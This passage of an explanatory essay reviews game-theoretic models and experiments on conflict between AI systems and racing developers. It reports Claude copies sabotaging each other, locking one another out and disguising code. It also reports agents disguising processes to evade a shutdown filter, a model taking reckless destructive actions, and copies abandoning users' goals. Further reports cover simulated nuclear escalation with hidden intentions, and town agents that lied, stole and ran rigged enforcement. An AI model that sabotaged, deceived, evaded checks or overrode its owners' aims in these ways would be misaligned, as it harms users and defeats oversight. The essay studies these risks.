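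This happens whenever A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 20 points, which is again the two sides' combined losses from war as a share of the prize. AI progress could produce shifts of that size within months. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that hidden information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as states approach advanced AI, because the state that falls behind can't rely on the leader's promises. The same reasoning applies to two AI systems if one is about to get a much larger data centre.

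A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. Suppose surprise raises the attacker's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. A expects 65 from striking first, and B expects 45. They would need 110 between them for both to accept peace, but the prize is only 100. Fast cyberattacks could make surprise more valuable and would leave the defender less time to find out whether an attack was real.

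AI may make promises easier to keep. Two systems could hand part of their money or computing power to a program that releases it only if both comply, or publish code that visibly carries out the agreement. The language models in *CoopEval* achieved most of the possible gain from cooperation when the game enforced their contracts. In a real conflict, though, one system's owner might retrain it or replace it with a system that never made the agreement. One side may also be able to seize the computer running the program that holds the deposit.

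The same tools would make threats more believable. Suppose A can spend 5 to do 50 worth of damage to B. If B refuses to pay, A gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so B can often ignore it. But if A can prove it will carry out the threat automatically, B is better off paying anything up to 50. B's best protection may be an equally firm policy of never paying, but if A doesn't know about the policy or doesn't believe it, the damage happens anyway.

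Competition to commit first is especially dangerous. In the original example, A could bind itself to reject any share below 65. If B hears of this in time, it is better off accepting 35 than fighting for 30. B could equally bind itself to reject anything below 45, and then A would be better off accepting 55. Whoever commits first gets the better deal, so both have a reason to hurry. If each commits before it hears from the other, their demands add up to 110 and war is certain. A government may need weeks to bind itself so firmly, but a computer program could do it in a fraction of a second, before it has learned much about its rival.

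### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes lose their value if the parties split them. Two systems can't each have sole control of the same satellite, and a program can't have two incompatible designs. If A can only get 100 or nothing, the parties can't agree on a share between 50 and 70.

A lottery usually solves the problem of a prize that can't be divided, such as the satellite. If A has a 60% chance of winning the lottery and B 40%, each has the same chance as in a war and avoids the loss of 10 from fighting. A could also take the satellite and pay B, or they could take turns. But the loser may fight anyway, so Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem and not a separate cause of war.

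AI probably makes it easier to settle disputes by lottery, since two systems could run one that neither can rig and transfer control automatically. The exception is a prize that would let its owner permanently overrule everyone else. The loser would never have another chance to enforce the terms, so it would have a very strong reason to refuse the result.

### Different standards of fairness

Two sides can fail to reach a deal even when both know the odds and keep their promises, because many deals are possible and each side may insist on a different one. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) gives this as his main reason for thinking that alignment and intelligence are not enough to prevent conflict. He builds on a research agenda by Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between advanced AI systems.

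Suppose A's rule is that shares should match strength, so it rejects anything below 60. B's rule is that equal shares are fair, and it will concede at most 55 to A to keep the peace. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 would be better than war for both, but at least one of them rejects each such split. Refusing unfair offers can benefit a system like B in the long run, even if it means a war over a few points, because a system known to accept any offer slightly better than war will get only such offers. A system could acquire this habit of refusal in training or by imitating people.

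Torges compares AI systems from different developers with people from different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The average offer among Western students is usually between 42% and 48%, but across fifteen small-scale societies it ranged from 25% to 57%. Players who learned among generous neighbours might reject offers that are normal elsewhere. Torges considers the evidence from games between members of different cultures to be weak, because distrust of strangers could explain the same results.

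Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as a historical example. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to it. Torges argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would not necessarily have done better. They might still have started with different assumptions about whether a threat was a bluff, and there is no rule of reasoning for deciding which starting assumptions are correct.

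Torges accepts that very capable systems might agree on a reasonable standard, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems. The choice of standard also helps one side and hurts the other, so the systems would have to bargain over it, and then perhaps over how to bargain. This objection seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Large companies with different ideas of fairness settle most of their disputes, partly because they can toss a coin or hire an arbitrator. But companies can also turn to courts, and a single failure to settle would be catastrophic if the weapons were destructive enough.

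Torges thinks developers should therefore coordinate before the systems exist. At that stage they know a catastrophic conflict would be bad for them but don't know which bargaining rule would favour their own system, so they have less to disagree about. They could train their systems to be compatible or build one system together. A close race makes this harder, because each developer may settle its design before seeing the other's.

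### Three copies with incompatible orders

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that combined hidden information with an indivisible prize. Three copies of a Claude model each had their own computer and access to a fourth computer that ran a Python program. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language from the others, so at most one could succeed. None initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

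All the models soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction. They locked one another out of accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as something harmless or as another copy's. No one had told them to attack anybody. They sabotaged one another while trying to finish the ordinary programming tasks they had been given.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four types. Some conflicts ended by force, when one copy locked out the rest, and some ended in passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, when every copy agreed to stop or to settle the matter another way. The rest were unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

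That figure does not show that in some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one copy locked out its rivals before reversing this and making peace. A late truce is fine when the copies are competing over a computer program, but it would not help in time if the lockout had cut the power to a hospital. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly.

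The truces usually began when a copy realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile, as the bargaining model would predict once hidden information is revealed. The copies then removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 instead held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The copy assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers accepted the result. Their users had not agreed to this, which shows that an AI system can avoid a conflict by giving up its owner's aim. An owner at war might train its systems not to do this.

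A similar case had already occurred by accident. Something kept shutting down programs run by a group of agents. The agents gave new programs disguised names, launched decoys and wrote scripts to shut down duplicates. They wrongly assumed that a filter was reacting to words in their reasoning. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Measurements of its internal activity indicate that it represents these actions as transgressive while it takes them, so knowing the rules better would not be enough to stop it.

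The experiment is good evidence that conflicting orders can produce sabotage without hostile intent, but weaker evidence that newer models will make peace. All three copies came from the same model, which avoids the clash of standards that Torges fears. They could also appeal to a person with authority over all of them, which rival states cannot do.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested AI systems in a setting with higher stakes and no common authority. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each side had 30 options,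 from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

The figure 95% spread with news of the results, but reports differed on what it measured. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats in its headline, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as writing that nuclear use was "near-universal". In the paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, also in 95%.

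The second figure is probably a little too high as a measure of deliberate use. Payne counted every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on his escalation scale. A threat to destroy cities ranks above such a strike, so it counts even if the player has fired nothing. He also counted actions that the game randomly made more severe. Even so, 20 of the 21 games reached this level. In the other, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals.

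Full nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two a simulated accident turned a less extreme nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into an attack on cities. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, however badly it was losing. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear move of any kind.

Hidden resolve decided several games. Claude usually did what it had announced when the action was minor, but at higher levels of escalation it mostly acted more aggressively than announced. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took an earlier empty threat by GPT-5.2 as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened to attack cities and won.

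GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all its open-ended games against other models and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of them. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which players lose the incentive to be cautious when everyone knows which round is last. However, the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, a model that seems peaceful when tested with plenty of time may not be peaceful when time runs out.

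#### How much the game itself caused

The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won. A player could win with an all-out nuclear attack if its opponent did not launch one on the same turn. Every game had a winner, and one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, so there was almost no settlement that both players would have preferred to continuing. In Fearon's model, war is puzzling because such a settlement does exist. The AI models' refusal to make concessions is less surprising under these rules.

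Some of the instructions also encouraged nuclear use. In one crisis, the models were told that the side which struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war only once, on turn four of that crisis. A model that follows such a briefing may be showing obedience more than aggression. But real commanders could receive intelligence that is just as alarming and wrong.

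Simulated accidents in the 21 games could only make an action more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 of them and objects that each model's totals therefore include actions it did not choose. It adds that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or anything more severe in at most 11% of its actions. These points fairly correct headlines that made the models look eager for war, but the danger remains because one strike in a long crisis can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

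Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the games provide data about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They suspect that models escalate because their training texts contain a great deal about threats and resolve, and little about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. These points limit what we can learn from the games about human leaders, but they matter less for predicting conflict between AI systems, since a system that learned to escalate from its training texts would still escalate.

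Other simulations have produced only partly similar results. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, describes an earlier war game in which all five language models escalated in some form, in some cases as far as nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback, so such training may reduce escalation. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, the researcher Leo Keay reports on simulations of specific future wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually occurred when a side was about to lose a regional war, and often stayed limited. Stalemates and pauses were more common than victories.

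Keay's work is not a strict replication, because he gave the model a library of military doctrine and historical cases and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. The contrast suggests that rules and instructions affect the results at least as much as the model does. Payne's three models are also well behind the best systems of late 2026, and 21 games are too few to measure how often rare events such as full nuclear war occur.

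### Why a government might let AI systems decide

Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. But armed forces use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and advice, and according to Stanford HAI, many countries are increasingly considering autonomous agents for important military and diplomatic decisions. Governments could hand over a great deal of control without giving an AI system formal command. If a system detects an attack, ranks the possible responses and leaves an officer 90 seconds to approve the first one, the officer has little chance to do anything but approve it.

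One reason for a government to delegate military decisions to AI systems is speed. If a cyberattack can disable its missiles within a minute, a defence that needs cabinet approval would come too late. Another reason may be that nuclear threats can be more believable when automated systems back them, because leaders have less power to hold back. Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that suggests this. A government might therefore give up some control deliberately, which would make a mistake harder to stop.

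Two governments, A and B, could both accept a risk of extinction that neither wants. Suppose each has a 30% chance of defeat in a coming crisis if both keep people in charge. If only one delegates to AI, its chance of defeat falls to 10% and its rival's rises to 50%. If both delegate, the advantages cancel and each again has a 30% chance of defeat. Each government that delegates also adds a 2% chance that the crisis ends in human extinction. Both governments count defeat as a loss of 100 and extinction as a loss of 500. The table gives A's expected loss, so lower numbers are better.

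| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 30 | 60 |
| **A delegates** | 20 | 50 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both governments delegate and expect a loss of 50, although they would expect a loss of only 30 if neither delegated. They run a 4% risk of extinction and are no safer from defeat than before. Over ten such crises, the chance of extinction would be about one in three.

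The result depends on how bad the governments think extinction is. With these numbers, delegating is the better choice for them as long as they consider extinction less than ten times as bad as defeat. Most people would surely consider it far worse than that, but a leader who expects to be killed after a defeat might not. Leaders may also underestimate the risk. If they believe that delegating adds 0.2% to the risk of extinction instead of 2%, they will delegate unless they consider extinction at least a hundred times as bad as defeat. Nobody has measured how much risk delegating really adds, and whether a war of this kind could kill everyone is a separate question.

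Delegation could also reduce the danger in some cases. An AI system might detect that an apparent missile launch was a sensor fault, and it could be given the power to block an attack but not to start one. A government that fears a surprise attack has less reason to want such a system, because an enemy might trick the system into blocking a genuine response. Governments are therefore under the most pressure to delegate dangerously when they think that striking first, or responding within seconds, would decide the war.

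## Simulated AI societies and models of AI races

Payne's crisis games and the fishing lake in GovSim each test AI systems on one kind of decision. Other studies follow a whole competition from a common start until it ends in collapse, victory or a stable order. These studies come closest to testing the full argument, because harm, the failure to stop it and permanent loss can all occur in one run. But researchers write the rules of each run, including how a participant dies, and those rules can determine the outcome.

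### Five towns of ten agents

The most elaborate of these simulations, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days in the spring of 2026. The towns had the same characters, map, rules and starting resources, and differed only in the language models that drove the agents. Four towns used a single model each. In the fifth, three agents ran on Grok, three on Gemini, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

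The agents could visit more than 40 places and use more than 120 tools, for example to talk, publish, pay one another or vote on laws. They could also punch other agents, steal their credits and set fire to buildings. The instructions and tool descriptions said that these acts were illegal.

Each agent lost energy constantly, and if its energy reached zero it died, meaning it stopped running for good. To recharge, it had to go home and pay in credits. Each agent began with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. The only other way an agent could die was under a law that let the agents vote to remove one of their number if 70% agreed.

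| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |

The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, a web page by Emergence AI, which built the simulation. The paper's breakdown by agent gives 237 violations for the mixed town instead of 352.

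The Claude town was peaceful, but its agents cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals, which suggests little real debate. Some agents also lied to their neighbours, saying they had no credits left and would soon shut down when the town's ledger showed they still had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims in the Claude town, more than in any other, although many were the same lie repeated to several listeners.

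The mixed town is the best small-scale model of a multipolar world. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. Kade, a Claude agent, had committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, and Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. The Grok agents, by contrast, were more peaceful in the mixed town, where 0.4% of their actions were violations, compared with 4.6% in their own town.

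Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it, and that testing one model in isolation is therefore not enough. Kade's retaliation supports this. The change in the Grok agents is weaker evidence, because Grok played only three of the ten characters in the mixed town, and none of them was Anchor. Anchor, whose profile calls for "physical confrontations", committed most of the crimes when other researchers later ran towns with only Grok agents.

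### How the agents died

The two extinct towns may not be a clear contrast between mismanagement and harmful rivalry. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly ever harmed one another. According to Emergence AI, they failed to do what was needed to survive. This is close to mismanagement, although each agent neglected its own energy rather than a shared resource. In the Grok town, two agents fought within hours of the start, and five had broken the rules by the end of the first day. Everyone was dead within four days, but that does not necessarily mean the agents destroyed each other.

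In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) examined the published logs and found that the deaths appeared to come from lack of energy, not from crime. Theft could in principle kill an agent, because a victim without credits cannot recharge, but agents died while they still held credits they could have used to recharge.

The Gemini town also suggests that both extinctions resulted mainly from neglect. Its agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days and the Grok agents committed 183 in about four, roughly 46 a day in both towns, yet every Gemini agent survived. Fighting may have distracted the Grok agents from looking after themselves, but violence at that rate was not enough to wipe out a town.

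At least one agent, Mira, died under its town's laws. Emergence AI reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as its last act of agency. This almost certainly happened in the mixed town, since no agents died in the Claude or Gemini towns, none voted in the GPT-5-mini town, and the Grok agents died because they ran out of energy.

The rules also let the agents replace their dead by voting to create new agents, but only the survivors of the mixed town seriously tried. They proposed a newcomer called Lux. The town hall software marked the proposal as carried out, and two agents published a letter of welcome, but Lux never appeared.

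### Enforcing the rules

In the original towns, agents could report crimes at the police station, but the reports had no consequences. Hyland-Wood and colleagues wanted to know what would change if they did. They could not get the original program, so they rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs and ran it 79 times. All the agents used a newer Grok model, because Grok's town had ended worst. Each run lasted only two or three simulated days, so the researchers made energy fall five times faster.

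The first results confirmed that outcomes depend heavily on the rules for survival. Every agent died of energy loss in the first two trial runs, so the researchers added paid work. They then did three runs in which nothing stopped or punished crime. The run with 33 crimes ended with seven of the ten agents alive. The other two runs had only four crimes in total but collapsed, leaving two and three survivors.

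Next, the researchers had the software check every action and block the criminal ones. This stopped the rivalry and reduced crime to zero in all three runs, but one town still shrank to three agents because agents let their energy run out. In the second study, the software also blocked crime, and agents with credits recharged automatically when their energy ran out. None of the five towns collapsed.

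Punishment worked much less well. Across five runs of each setup, the agents committed 191 crimes when nobody enforced the rules, and 267 and 260 under two systems that punished proven crimes. Few victims reported crimes, because they had to walk to the police station to do so. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore let agents file reports from anywhere. When the town kept a signed record of every action, 92% of reports led to a conviction, compared with 42% when cases relied on witnesses. The agents committed 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it.

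Even then, a punished agent typically committed another crime within an hour of simulated time. Nearly all the punishments fell on Anchor, an agent whose profile includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and which committed 86% of the crimes in that study. So the experiment mostly tested whether punishment can stop one agent from following its instructions. Punishment might work better on agents with something to lose. Among the other nine agents, crimes fell from 28 to 11 when proof was certain, but they had also been told it was certain, which may be what deterred them.

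The last study is the most relevant to a world without a central authority. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform that checked actions and judged reports. While that organisation was honest, no agent committed a crime. When the researchers made it cheat, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against the others. When the other two organisations also had to approve each action, using a record that all three held, the same attempts to cheat led to no crimes and no false convictions.

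The victims kept filing complaints that had no effect, and none proposed removing an agent of the dishonest organisation, although the rules allowed it. This bears on the second premise, because if one competitor also enforces the rules, the rules may not protect the others, and the others may not respond even when they can see that something is wrong.

The success of blocking is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers knew in advance which four tools could do harm (threats now counted as a crime too), and a program that refuses those tools will prevent their use whatever the agents want. Agents could still deceive one another in ordinary messages, and they had no means of attacking the software that checked them. Two of the three researchers also designed the record-keeping system that performed best, though they reduced the risk of bias by registering their plans in advance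 and publishing every run.

### From simulated towns to civilisation

The original study's published results come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration several times and the towns turned out broadly the same, while Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe the study as having one run per model. The number of runs matters because chance has a large effect on the results. In the rebuilt town, three runs under identical rules produced anywhere from 0 to 33 crimes. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between no crimes in the Claude town and 683 in the Gemini town, but it could explain smaller differences between the towns.

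Akkil and colleagues also ran the agents on small, cheap models to keep down the cost of a 15-day run. These were not the companies' best models at the time, and by late 2026 they were well behind. A stronger model would probably remember to recharge, so the fate of the GPT-5-mini town is poor evidence about the systems that might one day run a power grid. The violence is harder to dismiss, because some of it may reflect obedience, which doesn't go away as models improve. The agents read in their instructions that punching and intimidating others would raise their influence, and in the next sentence that physical violence was criminal.

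The most important omission from the towns was a human population, so the agents could not deprive anyone of food, water or a say in government. The agents' deaths depended on a number that the designers chose, and automatic recharging would have prevented many of them. The extinction of two towns and the survival of two others therefore don't show whether competing AI systems would kill humanity. In Critch's production web scenario, AI-run firms do extremely well while people die out. If those firms had been the agents in a simulated town, the researchers would have recorded ten survivors and a thriving economy, but not the human deaths.

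### Why racing teams take risks

Unlike simulated societies, mathematical models represent only incentives. The best-known one describes a race between developers, although the same incentives could act on AI systems that design their own successors. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

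Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. In return, it adds ε to the chance of a disaster if it wins. It wins with probability 1/n, so this costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

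s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own shortcuts, but a shortcut still improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the strongest team always wins, but it has to keep its safety low enough that the second strongest won't try to overtake it. With a lead of Δ, the highest safety level it can choose is Δ/e. Above that, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own safety to get ahead. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Adding teams increases the risk because it shrinks the average lead, which, with μ = 2, is 0.67 for two teams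 and 0.33 for five.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take larger risks to compensate. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases when μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
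| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge about capability raises the risk because weak teams learn that they need to gamble and strong teams learn that a rival is close behind. The risk is lowest when teams lack this knowledge, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone who wants developers to be open about their progress. But the model covers only openness about capability. Its teams can't inspect one another's precautions or make agreements that depend on them.

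More teams can also make a race safer. When capability matters much more than shortcuts (μ = 6), e is 0.5, and each team knows only its own strength, the chance of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The alarming figures depend heavily on enmity. If teams consider a disaster ten times as bad as losing, e is 0.1. With μ = 2 and five teams, the chance of disaster then falls from 60–67% to 0–12%, depending on what the teams know. Developers who expected a disaster to kill them would presumably have similarly low enmity, unless they underestimated the danger or thought a rival's victory would also be fatal. The model does not specify what the disaster is. It also assumes that the first AI determines the outcome, so it covers how a dangerous system might be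 built but not what many such systems would do to one another afterwards.

An economic model supports the point about crowded races. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence). Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom.

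### Developers who copy the winners

The teams in these models work out their best choice. Real developers may instead imitate whoever is doing well, which brings the race closer to the selection among AI systems described earlier. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model developers that copy rivals with higher earnings. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions, but it loses everything with probability p. (Here s stands for speed, not safety.)

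Suppose that the prize for finishing first is 100, that all other income is negligible by comparison, that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and that p, the chance of losing the prize through unsafe work, is 50%. Two safe developers share the prize and get 50 each. Two unsafe developers also share it, but their speed raises the value of each share to 75, and the risk of losing it reduces the expected value to 37.5. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the whole prize, which is worth 150 because of its speed and 75 after allowing for the risk.

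| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 75 | 37.5 |

This is the same dilemma that the two firms faced over testing. More generally, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the risk p is greater than 1 − 1/s, but imitation favours safety only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed s of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the risk lies between them, developers who copy one another end up working unsafely, although all would earn more by being safe. Extra teams widen this range because a larger group is more likely to include one that cuts corners and wins.

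Above 78%, the danger to each developer is large enough to keep it careful without regulation. Below 33%, unsafe work is better even for the developers as a group, and Han and colleagues argue that safety rules would do harm by slowing innovation. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a review that covers this line of work, warns that punishing every unsafe developer, whatever the risk, can suppress useful innovation.

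The results change again when the prize is a long way off. Developers then depend mainly on what they earn during the race, and safe ones tend to prevail. Han and colleagues find that developers in some of these long races are too cautious, and that society would gain if they took more risks.

"Society" in this model means only the developers. In an extension of the model, one developer's disaster also harms the others, but nobody outside the race. That may be reasonable for a product that can ruin the company that makes it, but not for a technology that might kill bystanders. A 10% risk of disaster could be worth taking for the developers and still be terrible for everyone else. The thresholds therefore show when developers would be better off with rules, and the public would often need those rules at a lower level of risk.

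### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested similar ideas on 338 people. They played in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose between safe work, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe work, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

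Players who won or tied could lose all their points if they had chosen unsafe work, and the risk rose with how often they had chosen it. For a player who always chose it, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For one who chose it half the time, the risk was half as high. Over a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who were always safe would get 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%.

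The theory implies that players should be much more careful when the risk is 90% than when it is 60%. Those two risks lie on opposite sides of the 78% threshold in the baseline model of Han and colleagues, though the laboratory game was shorter and paid differently. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a comparison of the two groups and found no significant difference. They also predicted that risk-seeking people would choose unsafe work more often, but found no sign of that.

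The finding in the title came from a later search through the data. Players who were behind chose unsafe work more often than those who were ahead, but the statistical support is thin. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a result, was 0.048 when the analysis accounted for each player's first move and 0.113 when it didn't. Researchers usually require less than 0.05. The pattern also held only after rounds in which both players had been safe. If a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly reversed.

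A rival's behaviour was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose unsafe work were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the idea that one careless developer makes others careless, but it is a correlation, since both players were reacting to everything that had happened before. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show that competition made people take more risks.

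Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model in which players always play safe, always play unsafe, or start with either move and then copy their rival's last one. The model reproduces the general pattern of the results, but only with a great deal of randomness. At the best fit, a player who meets someone whose strategy earns 50 points more adopts it only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also fitted the model to results from only three groups, which is not a demanding test.

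### What each result depends on

Each of these studies reaches its result under particular assumptions, and a fairly modest change to them would often overturn it.

| Study | Key assumption | Result | Change that would overturn or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akkil and colleagues | An agent that forgets to recharge dies, even if it has credits | Two of five towns died out | Agents with credits recharge automatically |
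| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | All crimes use four known tools, and agents can't attack the checks | Blocking stopped all crime; punishment did not stop the main offender | Agents find other ways to do harm, or the main offender has no instructions to cause conflict |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Losing to a rival is about as bad as a disaster | More teams and more knowledge usually raise the risk | Teams consider a disaster ten times as bad as losing, which makes the risk small |
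| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms share a fixed pool of resources | More firms means more speed and more risk | The newcomer is a cautious public body, which can improve matters in some cases |
| Han and colleagues | The prize is near and far larger than other income | At intermediate risks, unsafe developers take over | The prize is distant, so safe developers tend to prevail |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | The analysis takes account of each player's first move | Players who fall behind take more risks | Leaving out the first move, which makes the result statistically insignificant |

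## What could stop or contain the competition

Researchers decide when a simulated competition ends, but a real one would continue until something stopped it. One system might defeat the others, the rivals might hold one another back, or they and their owners might make lasting agreements. The second premise is false if any of these happens before the damage becomes irreversible.

### A single winner

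*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as an authority that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a machine, a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone obeys because its followers favour one another. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could forbid an arms race, stop Hanson's colonisers from spending everything on ships, and change which traits help an AI system to spread.

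Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because people have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. But this trend has never produced a singleton. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that even after the Cold War, other countries and companies were strong enough to check the American government.

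In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the first project to reach superintelligence may advance so quickly that it can disable its competitors. A human organisation with such a lead might hesitate to use it, or might lose it if a disloyal employee sold its secrets. These restraints would be weaker for an AI system, because its parts could all serve one goal.

Wu's dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), replies that none of this is certain. The leader's progress may slow, which would let others catch up. Some rivals may work in secret, so the leader won't know whom to attack. Building a defence also usually takes less time than conquering everyone. Wu's example is the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before the Soviet Union without gaining control of the world. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because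 American leaders had moral and political reasons to hold back, and Bostrom argues that an AI system might have none.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this dispute into a model. Suppose a leading system needs A days to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival reaches the same stage of development L days later and then needs D days to prepare a defence. The leader can win if

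A < L + D

| Rival's lag (L) | Time to prepare a defence (D) | Defence is ready | Time to prepare an attack (A) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 days | Day 50 | 60 days | Both survive |
| 200 days | 20 days | Day 220 | 60 days | The leader wins |
| 30 days | 20 days | Day 50 | 15 days | The leader wins |

The speed of AI progress is missing from the formula because both systems grow for the same period in the model. Speed could still matter indirectly, because if systems improve very quickly, a rival that is 30 days behind will be much weaker than the leader, so the leader may need less time to prepare an attack.

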